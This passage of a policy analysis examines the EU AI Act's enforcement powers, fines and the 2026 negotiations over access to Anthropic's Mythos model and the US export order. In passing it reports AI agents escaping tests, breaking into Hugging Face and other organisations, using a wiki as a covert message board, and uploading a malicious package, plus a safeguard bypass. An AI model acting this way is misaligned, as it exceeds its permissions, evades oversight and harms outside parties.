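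Uncertainty about Europe's share of revenue therefore doesn't change the conclusion that cheap rules are worth obeying, but it could change the conclusion about expensive ones. Raising the share from 5 to 25 per cent multiplies the stake by five, while moving from the bottom row to the top multiplies it by ten. The state of the chip market would thus be more useful than an exact figure for European sales in predicting Anthropic's response to a costly rule.

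The table probably understates the stake, since it ignores growth and the customers elsewhere who might follow the Europeans to a rival. If Anthropic had to keep paying for idle chips, the top row would rise to between $3.4 billion and $17 billion. But the company had about $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. It could survive several years without the EU, so a regulator should not expect it to give in quickly just because it was losing money.

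Europe's loss is less certain. ICLE cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the productivity gains from frontier models can be five to ten times what customers pay for them, though this probably describes successful users better than average ones. If European customers switched from Anthropic to another American developer and kept 95 per cent of the gains, they would lose 25 to 50 cents a year for every dollar they had been spending on Claude. Anthropic would lose 70 cents of profit per dollar if its chips had no other use, but only 7 cents if it could replace nine-tenths of the profit. Which side loses more therefore depends on the chip market and the quality of the substitute. Europe's share of revenue doesn't affect the comparison, because both losses grow in proportion to European spending.

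The balance changes if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all leave. Together they cannot lose more per year than European customers pay them. If Europe's gains from using their models are five times that spending, Europe would lose more than the developers if the remaining models delivered less than four-fifths of the benefit. The Commission can therefore threaten one developer much more believably than all three, and its position would be weakest if they all refused to obey the same rule.

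## What the European Union can force a frontier AI developer to do

The Commission can credibly threaten a developer only with what the law allows it to do. Four articles of the AI Act set out its powers over general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand information, Article 92 lets it evaluate models, Article 93 lets it require changes, up to withdrawal of the model, and Article 101 lets it impose fines. The AI Office investigates, and the Commission takes the formal decisions.

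The Commission uses these powers to enforce two sets of duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the Commission's guidance lists four such risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks by AI, and large-scale manipulation.

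### Demanding information and testing the model

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents a provider must already keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines. A provider can answer through its lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

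If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it but cannot take the documents itself. In competition cases its officials may search a company's offices, but none of these four articles gives them that power over AI developers.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office called its first requests "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company risks a fine for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. The AI Act has no such distinction, so an AI developer that ignored one of these requests would risk a fine even without a formal decision.

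The AI Office's second power is to evaluate a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may do this if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives, and it can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, specifies what access the Commission can demand. This access can include the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code, the computers that host it, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed so that a slow connection doesn't prevent serious testing. It can also tell the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do, since a company that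 could watch the tests might learn how to pass them.

If a provider refuses access, the Commission can still buy an account and test the product as any customer could. But it could not test anything the provider does not sell, including versions without safeguards, which testers need to find out the worst a model can do. European officials also could not copy the weights of a hosted model without the provider's help. For access to either, the Commission would again depend on the threat of a fine.

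### Requiring changes, up to withdrawal

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply risks a fine, so these requests are orders in practice.

The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has already raised serious and substantiated concern. A developer can therefore delay that order by blocking the evaluation, though it may be fined for doing so. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without first meeting this condition. In an emergency, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it finds a likely breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

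A negotiated result is more likely. The AI Office can begin a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct without admitting a breach. He warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, other developers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

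A provider of a hosted model could in theory ignore a withdrawal order and keep answering requests from Europe, because the Commission cannot shut off access itself. Article 93 applies to providers, so the Commission would need other law to give a binding order to a cloud company that resells the model. It probably wouldn't need such an order, because European banks and hospitals would be reluctant to keep using a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have far larger European businesses to protect. The provider would also find it hard to bill European companies while openly defying the withdrawal order.

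The bigger problem is that withdrawal takes the AI model away from Europeans who have done nothing wrong. A software company in Lyon that built its product on the AI model would have to rewrite and retest that product, while its competitors in Boston would not. This loss, D in the formal model, is much larger if customers cannot move to another American developer.

Withdrawal may also fail to remove the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which has a large office in Paris. The break-in did not depend on OpenAI having European customers, so if the Commission had banned the models from sale in Europe, Europeans would have lost the products and still been exposed to a similar accident. Withdrawal makes more sense against risks that come from using the product, such as criminals planning attacks with a chatbot, although they might get access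 through another country.

A milder restriction would do Europe less harm. For example, the Commission could make a developer switch off an agent that acts on its own but leave the ordinary chatbot available. Customers can also limit the damage from a withdrawal. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German article for people who build software with AI, advises them to list the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk and to rehearse a switch to a second supplier. If many companies did this, a withdrawal would do less damage, and developers would have more reason to believe that the Commission might order one.

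### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to breaching the Act's main duties, refusing to answer or giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, and failing to carry out a required measure. *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, by the law firm Freshfields, lists the same grounds under a single maximum. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but the legal text does not support this.

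The lower figure probably comes from Article 99, reproduced in *Chapter XII* on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. That article allows fines of up to 1 per cent or €7.5 million for misleading a national authority or one of the private bodies that certify AI systems. It does not apply when a model developer misleads the Commission. If it did, the maximum fine for a developer that hid a serious breach from the Commission would be a third as large.

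The maximum fine depends on turnover in "the preceding financial year". In EU competition law, this normally means the year before the Commission's decision. If the same reading applies here, the maximum fine for a fast-growing company would be based on much less than its current income. A fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 would be limited to about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, the company takes in that much in about eighteen hours.

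| Turnover on which the fine rests | Amount | Ceiling at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.585 billion | $138 million |
| Anthropic, 2026, if the fourth quarter only matches the third | About $50 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $392 million |

The Commission could therefore raise Anthropic's maximum fine more than tenfold by deciding in January 2027 instead of December 2026. A firm growing this fast may lose by delaying a penalty, although firms usually gain from delay. If revenue grows by a factor of g in a year, the maximum fine is 3/g per cent of the current year's revenue. That is 1.5 per cent for a company whose sales doubled and 6 per cent for one whose sales halved.

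The same breach could cost Google many times what it would cost Anthropic, even if both earned the same amount from AI in Europe. Freshfields reads the ceiling on fines as a share of the whole group's turnover, which would include Alphabet's advertising, and Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion.

The maximum fine of $138 million is large enough to enforce the previous section's paperwork rule, which cost $100 million a year. It is far too small to enforce the rule that cost about $1.4 billion a year, since it equals about five weeks of that cost. Even the 2027 maximum would equal only a little more than a year of it. To enforce such a rule, the Commission would have to threaten the company's access to the market.

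A penalty that grew every day could close this gap. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission charge up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a platform disobeys. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for calculating amounts, but it sets no rate and does not clearly create the power to impose one. The Commission could presumably bring a second case against a provider that paid one fine and carried on, though that would take time.

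Fines may also be well below the ceiling. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the provider has promised to do. It must tell the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Whether the Commission would get the money

Regulators have imposed very large fines under the EU's data-protection law but have collected little of the largest ones. Ireland's regulator handles many of the biggest cases because companies such as Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters in Dublin. Between 2018, when the law took effect, and early 2026, it imposed more than €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent of that.

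Unlike Clearview, Meta and TikTok have offices, staff and bank accounts within the regulator's reach. They have not paid most of their fines because they appealed, and the Irish regulator cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. Some of these cases have already taken years. In the meantime, the company keeps the money and sometimes continues the practice the regulator objected to.

The Commission is in a better position than the Irish regulator to collect its fines. Under the EU's founding treaties, its fines are enforceable through the courts of every member state, and an appeal does not automatically suspend payment. In competition cases, a company that appeals normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google in 2024, seven years after the Commission imposed it, but Google could not avoid paying by prolonging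 the case.

For AI models, the Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, and time spent in court does not count towards it. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have European offices and customers who owe them money, so the Commission should be able to collect fines from them. It would have much more trouble collecting from a developer that gives its model away and has no property in Europe. DeepSeek could leave a fine unpaid, as Clearview has done with fines from European data protection regulators.

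### The first months of enforcement

The unit in the AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission that the Office had too few resources for its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

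The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies, which the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name. Cornelißen puts the number at more than thirty, which is almost one company for each member of the evaluation unit. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help its small staff decide what to investigate.

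Most of these requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites. At the time, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. The requests were a sensible way to find out who was ignoring the law, but they are weak evidence of whether the Office could make a leading developer do something expensive.

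OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. If the report was late, the Commission could fine OpenAI without taking any product away from Europeans.

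On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On the same day, researchers published details of an attack in May by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a site that distributes software code. Cornelißen thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents, but he thinks a recall is unlikely.

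In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a recent Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Office had found the documents that the companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act even covers models that escape from testing.

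OpenAI and Google had therefore cooperated without giving the Office everything it wanted. OpenAI's regional head of policy, Tom Gordon, said the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission, and Google said it was dedicated to meeting all applicable rules, The Next Web reported. No leading developer openly refused a request or threatened to leave Europe over one. Before August, when the AI Office and its outside evaluators could only ask for access, they had more difficulty getting it for some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

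The public record up to early December contains requests, incident reports and warnings, but no fine or withdrawal. That is a normal pace for the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened a case against X within months, but did not fine the company until December 2025, more than two years after the duties for the largest platforms began. Answering questions costs a developer very little compared with what its European business is worth, so under the model, it should answer. We don't yet know what happens when the AI Office demands something that costs a developer a lot. The Office also has to consider how Washington might react, because President Trump threatened tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July under a different law.

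### Models that a company never sells

A developer can also keep a model inside the company and use it to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. The Commission cannot threaten to close the market to a model that the developer is not selling. Internal use is the hardest case for the claim that enforcement depends on market access.

Such a case has also occurred. OpenAI found in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role", as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. She argues that the Act may cover such models and that companies cannot assume it doesn't.

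Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the longer memorandum *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), sets out the legal argument that the Act can apply to AI a company uses only internally. The Act defines a system as a model combined with whatever people need to use it, such as an interface and tools. It covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, even if the company never sells the system. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer that builds its own model into such a system should count as having placed the model on the market. If OpenAI gave its staff in Dublin an internal coding agent, the model inside the agent would therefore fall under the Act.

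Apollo Research also considers systems used by employees outside Europe. The Act applies to some foreign systems if people use their output in the EU, so it might cover an internal system in California when the company sends the output to its European staff.

The contrary reading starts from the main text of the law, which covers companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models and does not mention putting those models into service. The European Commission describes the rules in the same terms in its published FAQ. Recital 97 also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. The law also exempts models made solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service.

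Each exception leaves room for argument. Apollo Research thinks the one for scientific research is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at a product differently. On that view, a model that helps to build the next commercial model would not qualify. Such a model may also fall outside the exception for internal use, because it may be essential to a product that the company sells. A model that breaks into another company's computers may fall outside it too, because it may well affect people's rights. But the Hugging Face incident happened during a test, which gives OpenAI a good argument under the exception for testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that developers had to report that incident but might not have to report future ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in, was already on sale, so the duty to report was easier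 to establish than it would be if only internal models were involved.

Apollo Research is not persuaded by the reading that excludes internal models, but it accepts that the question is open. Only the Court of Justice can settle it. California's frontier AI law is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

If the Act does apply, the Commission can base a fine on the developer's entire worldwide turnover, including revenue from other models, and collect it from the developer's property in Europe. A developer with a large European business would therefore have something to lose over a model it never sold there. But Article 93 lets the Commission restrict only the model concerned, so it could not withdraw Claude or ChatGPT from the market to punish a breach involving a separate internal model. A developer could also keep the internal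 model away from its European staff, which would weaken the legal argument for applying the Act to that model.

Developers may keep models internal more often. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. European rules could give developers another reason to keep models internal if the rules applied only to models on sale, since a developer would avoid them by releasing an older model and using the newest one itself. It would give up sales of the newest model but could still use it for research, which may be worth more to it than the European sales.

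The AI Office also has to know that a model exists before it can ask for the weights or test results. Customers and outside researchers can examine a product on sale, but usually only employees see an internal model. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead legislator on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". OpenAI also notified the AI Office of the incident. If an internal model had not yet caused visible damage, the Office would depend on what the developer chose to disclose or on an employee using the Office's whistleblower channel.

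## The dispute over European access to Anthropic's Mythos model

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and then decided which organisations could use it. No EU body had access for the next five months. Anthropic had not kept the model secret, as a developer might with an internal model, so the Commission knew which model it wanted and whom to ask. But the Commission could not threaten to take Mythos off the European market, because Anthropic was not offering it to the general public there or anywhere else.

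### What Mythos could do and who got it first

The first version, Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. It found more than 10,000 serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Such a model can help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that Anthropic repeatedly gave this risk of misuse as its reason for limiting access.

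The law firm CMS acknowledged in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that sceptics could dismiss this as publicity. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had got inside. Its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit. But the practice networks lacked some protections that real ones have, and AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. By June, the early fears of attacks seemed overstated, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026, *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*).

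Anthropic released the preview through Project Glasswing, a programme whose members may use it only for defence. The programme began with more than forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, according to Techzine. Around the start of June, Anthropic extended it to another 150 companies in 15 countries, which first had to meet its security requirements (ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*). The US government was also a member.

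### Five months of negotiation

The AI Office and Anthropic had held regular technical meetings since August 2025 about the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic had signed. After April, the Commission also held several meetings with the company about Mythos but did not get access to the model.

In early May, Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. The hearing went ahead without the company on 6 May. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the members that from 2 August Anthropic would fall under her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was calmer about the delay, saying companies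 were already successfully repairing their software with less sophisticated models.

OpenAI then offered the Commission its own model for finding and exploiting software flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, made the offer in a letter that Politico reported on 11 May. The same month, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, asking that ENISA get access to Mythos.

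Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to make the request in person, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg Law reported on 1 June in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained that ENISA could not use the model until the EU had set up secure access.

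Eleven days later, the US order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5, the newer version, and its sister model Fable 5. Some early testers, including the security company Dragos, kept the preview, while ENISA was cut off, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). However, ENISA probably had no working access at the time, so the order seems to have interrupted negotiations over access. An ENISA official had said in early June that the agency had no active access, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

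Washington lifted its controls on Fable 5 in July. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its powers, Commission officials said they were also talking to Anthropic and OpenAI about hacking incidents involving their models, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On 10 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, which he credited to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The day before, Anthropic had disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of software code, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

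ENISA waited more than three months after Anthropic's offer to get Mythos 5, but got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's newest version when ENISA got it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to verified organisations on 1 September, and ENISA did not have it, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By early December the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation of Mythos.

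### Inspecting a model and using it

News reports often called all of this a dispute over "access", although a regulator that inspects a model wants something different from an agency that uses it to protect computers.

| | Access to inspect | Access to use for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants it | The AI Office | ENISA, governments, banks, utilities |
| Purpose | To judge whether the developer is controlling the model's risks | To find and repair flaws in their own software |
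| What it involves | Possibly the weights, the source code and a version without safeguards | A working product, on the developer's terms |
| If the developer refuses | A possible fine, since 2 August 2026 | No penalty; they can look for another supplier |

Anthropic's June offer would have let ENISA use Mythos by joining Project Glasswing on the same terms as a company, including the limit to defensive work. OpenAI was offering the same kind of help, since Osborne said the aim was to make sure that Europe's institutions and utilities "are properly defended". A company that declines a request for this kind of access is turning away a customer, which breaks no rule.

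Officials added to the confusion because they wanted both. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that when Regnier welcomed the offer, he stressed the need for "a clear picture on the potential risks", which sounds more like a regulator's reason. Some of the work also overlaps. An agency that tests how well a model attacks a network learns what defenders should prepare for, and a regulator could use the same result to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

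Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to evaluate the riskiest models, and nobody has said that the Commission used it for ENISA's tests in September. BDM and The Next Web both present the tests as an example of Article 55, which they say lets regulators examine these models, but that article lists the duties of the companies that provide them. ENISA's access is therefore evidence that Anthropic agreed to a request, but it does not show whether the company would have obeyed a demand.

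If the Commission had made a formal demand, Anthropic could have objected that the Act does not cover a model that is not on the European market. A developer with an internal model could raise the same objection, which remains unsettled. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission holds that providers of advanced models have duties from the start of a model's main training until its retirement.

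The Commission would have had a better argument over Mythos than over a model used only inside the company. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. If any Glasswing member used Mythos in the EU, Anthropic may already have placed it on the market. BDM describes Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5. The Commission could argue that they are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic was selling Fable 5 in Europe. Both arguments were stronger in September than in April, when the programme was small and Fable 5 did not exist.

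Even a successful demand might produce results that soon go out of date. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses another. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with version 5.1 in under three months.

### Why access took so long

Anthropic had no European sales of Mythos to lose, so the Commission had nothing obvious to threaten. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic held back. OpenAI was also restricting its most capable hacking model to a few organisations, so it had equally little to lose in Europe by refusing, yet it approached the Commission itself. It had a commercial reason to do so, because Anthropic's reluctance gave it a chance to look like the more helpful supplier. Anthropic made its own offer less than three weeks after the news of OpenAI's letter, which suggests that competition may have influenced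 it, though nothing public confirms this.

The AI Office's lack of enforcement powers better explains what happened in the spring. In May, the Commission could not fine Anthropic if it refused access. The Commission evidently expected this to change, because Regnier said that once the powers took effect, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

Anthropic made its offer in June, two months before the powers began, when it could still have refused without penalty. ENISA got the model 39 days after they began, but because the offer came earlier, that timing is only weak support for this explanation. Anthropic may have acted early because it expected the Commission to be able to compel it in August. A company that expects to be compelled does better to agree while it can still set the conditions. Anthropic may also have agreed for unrelated reasons, and the Commission has not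 said whether pressure made any difference.

Anthropic reportedly also needed approval from Washington. Bloomberg Law wrote before the San Francisco visit that a final decision would probably need further approval, and ICT Business reported that the EU was seeking deeper talks with the US administration about advanced models. The June order is much stronger evidence of American control, because the Commission itself reported afterward that Anthropic's offer had not led to access. American control can explain part of the summer's delay. It is a weaker explanation for April and May, because Anthropic also declined to talk with members of the European Parliament, which did not require the American government's approval.

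There is also fairly good evidence that security arrangements caused delay. In June a source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández that the priority was to agree on terms for secure access. Anthropic had reason to insist on such terms, because anyone who broke into ENISA's account could have used Mythos to attack others. It also set security requirements for the companies in Project Glasswing. ENISA got OpenAI's model much faster, but it had already received earlier OpenAI models and may have had the arrangements in place. Outsiders can't easily tell a real security problem from an excuse, because a reluctant company can always ask for another safeguard and a slow agency can blame the company's conditions.

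These explanations apply to different months. Anthropic could put the Commission off in the spring because refusal carried no legal penalty, and the US order and the unsettled security terms probably account for most of the delay after 1 June. The size of the European market explains little, because although Anthropic sold other models in Europe, the AI Office had no power before August to put those sales at risk over Mythos.

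### Why Britain got access first

Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview and published its results in April, before the Commission had secured an offer of access. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in an article by The Decoder that the government had already acted on the findings. Yet Britain has a much smaller market than the EU, and it has no law requiring developers to get a licence or give AISI their models. If companies cooperated most with the governments of the largest markets, the EU should have got access before Britain.

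British officials also drew a clearer distinction between inspecting Mythos and using it than most reporting on Brussels did. While AISI tested the model, the government was separately negotiating for British banks to use it under supervision, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026).

AISI's expertise is one likely reason it got early access. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had given AI models the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier systems. This was useful to Britain and also to Anthropic, because a government laboratory with no stake in selling Mythos could confirm part of the company's startling claim about it. The AI Office had less to offer Anthropic. According to Politico, some of the office's officials thought it had too few staff and too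 little authority to handle a major crisis.

Anthropic may also have trusted AISI more because they had worked together before. AISI can only advise a developer, whereas the AI Office would soon be able to fine one for what it finds, so a company might reasonably hesitate to show the AI Office a weakness that it would show AISI. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic met regularly with the AI Office, so it did not avoid regulators altogether.

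Britain's close alliance with the United States could also explain its access. Crowdfund Insider described Britain as the only country outside the United States to secure such access. But most EU countries are also American allies, so this explanation depends on Britain's closer ties in intelligence and security. The April reports contain no direct evidence that those ties were the reason for the access.

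*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined in September to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI had not lost its expertise over the summer, so expertise was not enough to guarantee access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called the decision "just the start of what is to come" in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see foreign institutes that rely on early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, the alliance mattered in April and became less useful as American policy changed. But one missed test is weak evidence for that, and a company may leave out a tester for other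 reasons, such as a tight release schedule.

The news about Britain's AISI and the EU's ENISA broke in the same week but concerned different kinds of access. ENISA had received a model that selected partners had been using since June. AISI had lost the chance to examine a new model before anyone outside the company depended on it, when a developer can still fix a problem or postpone the release.

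Britain's early success is consistent with the principle that a regulator must control something an unwilling firm needs, because Anthropic was willing in April. It also shows that a government can learn a great deal about a model without that control, if the developer values its tests. In Emerson's terms, AISI had some power over Anthropic as long as Anthropic wanted the tests and could not easily get equally good ones elsewhere. Once Anthropic decided to release a model without them, AISI had no legal means of requiring them. The AI Office took longer to make progress, but if Anthropic refused it a formal evaluation now, the company would have to defend the refusal and could be fined.

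## The power of the developer's home government

A developer that dislikes a foreign country's rules can stop selling there within hours, but leaving its home country could take years. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco and many of their engineers nearby, and they do much of their computing in American data centres. American prosecutors can bring their managers to trial, and American courts can enforce judgments against the companies, without another country's help. A company could quickly copy a model's weights to a server abroad, but the US Commerce Department can require an export licence for that, and ignoring the requirement would expose the company's staff to prosecution.

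The Chinese founders of Manus, an AI start-up, tried to leave China. They moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell the company to Meta. The Chinese government reviewed the sale, reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country, and prohibited the deal in April 2026.

For a developer's home government, A in the earlier model (what a government can take or deny apart from customers) is close to the value of the whole company, as it was for ZTE when the United States cut off its supply of parts. A home government can therefore threaten a developer with a loss larger than the cost of complying with almost any rule. Its power is still limited by what its own law allows and by how much it would lose by hurting the developer.

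### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while only approved partners could use Mythos. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

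Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the problem was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote that Amodei had refused either to fix the problem or to take the model down (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon*). A source on Anthropic's side told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning of a security threat.

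At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before transferring either model to any other country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, and customers lost Fable by about ten o'clock that night.

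The same officials had spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. Once it received a legal order, the company complied in less than five hours. The order did not threaten Anthropic's access to American customers, the only people it could still lawfully serve without a licence. They lost the models only because the company could not separate them from foreigners. The United States is Anthropic's largest market, but Lutnick did not need to threaten the company's access to it.

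The government then lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that he could change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable at this stage.

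Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests before the main model answers them. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos, such as ENISA, had to wait longer.

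### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

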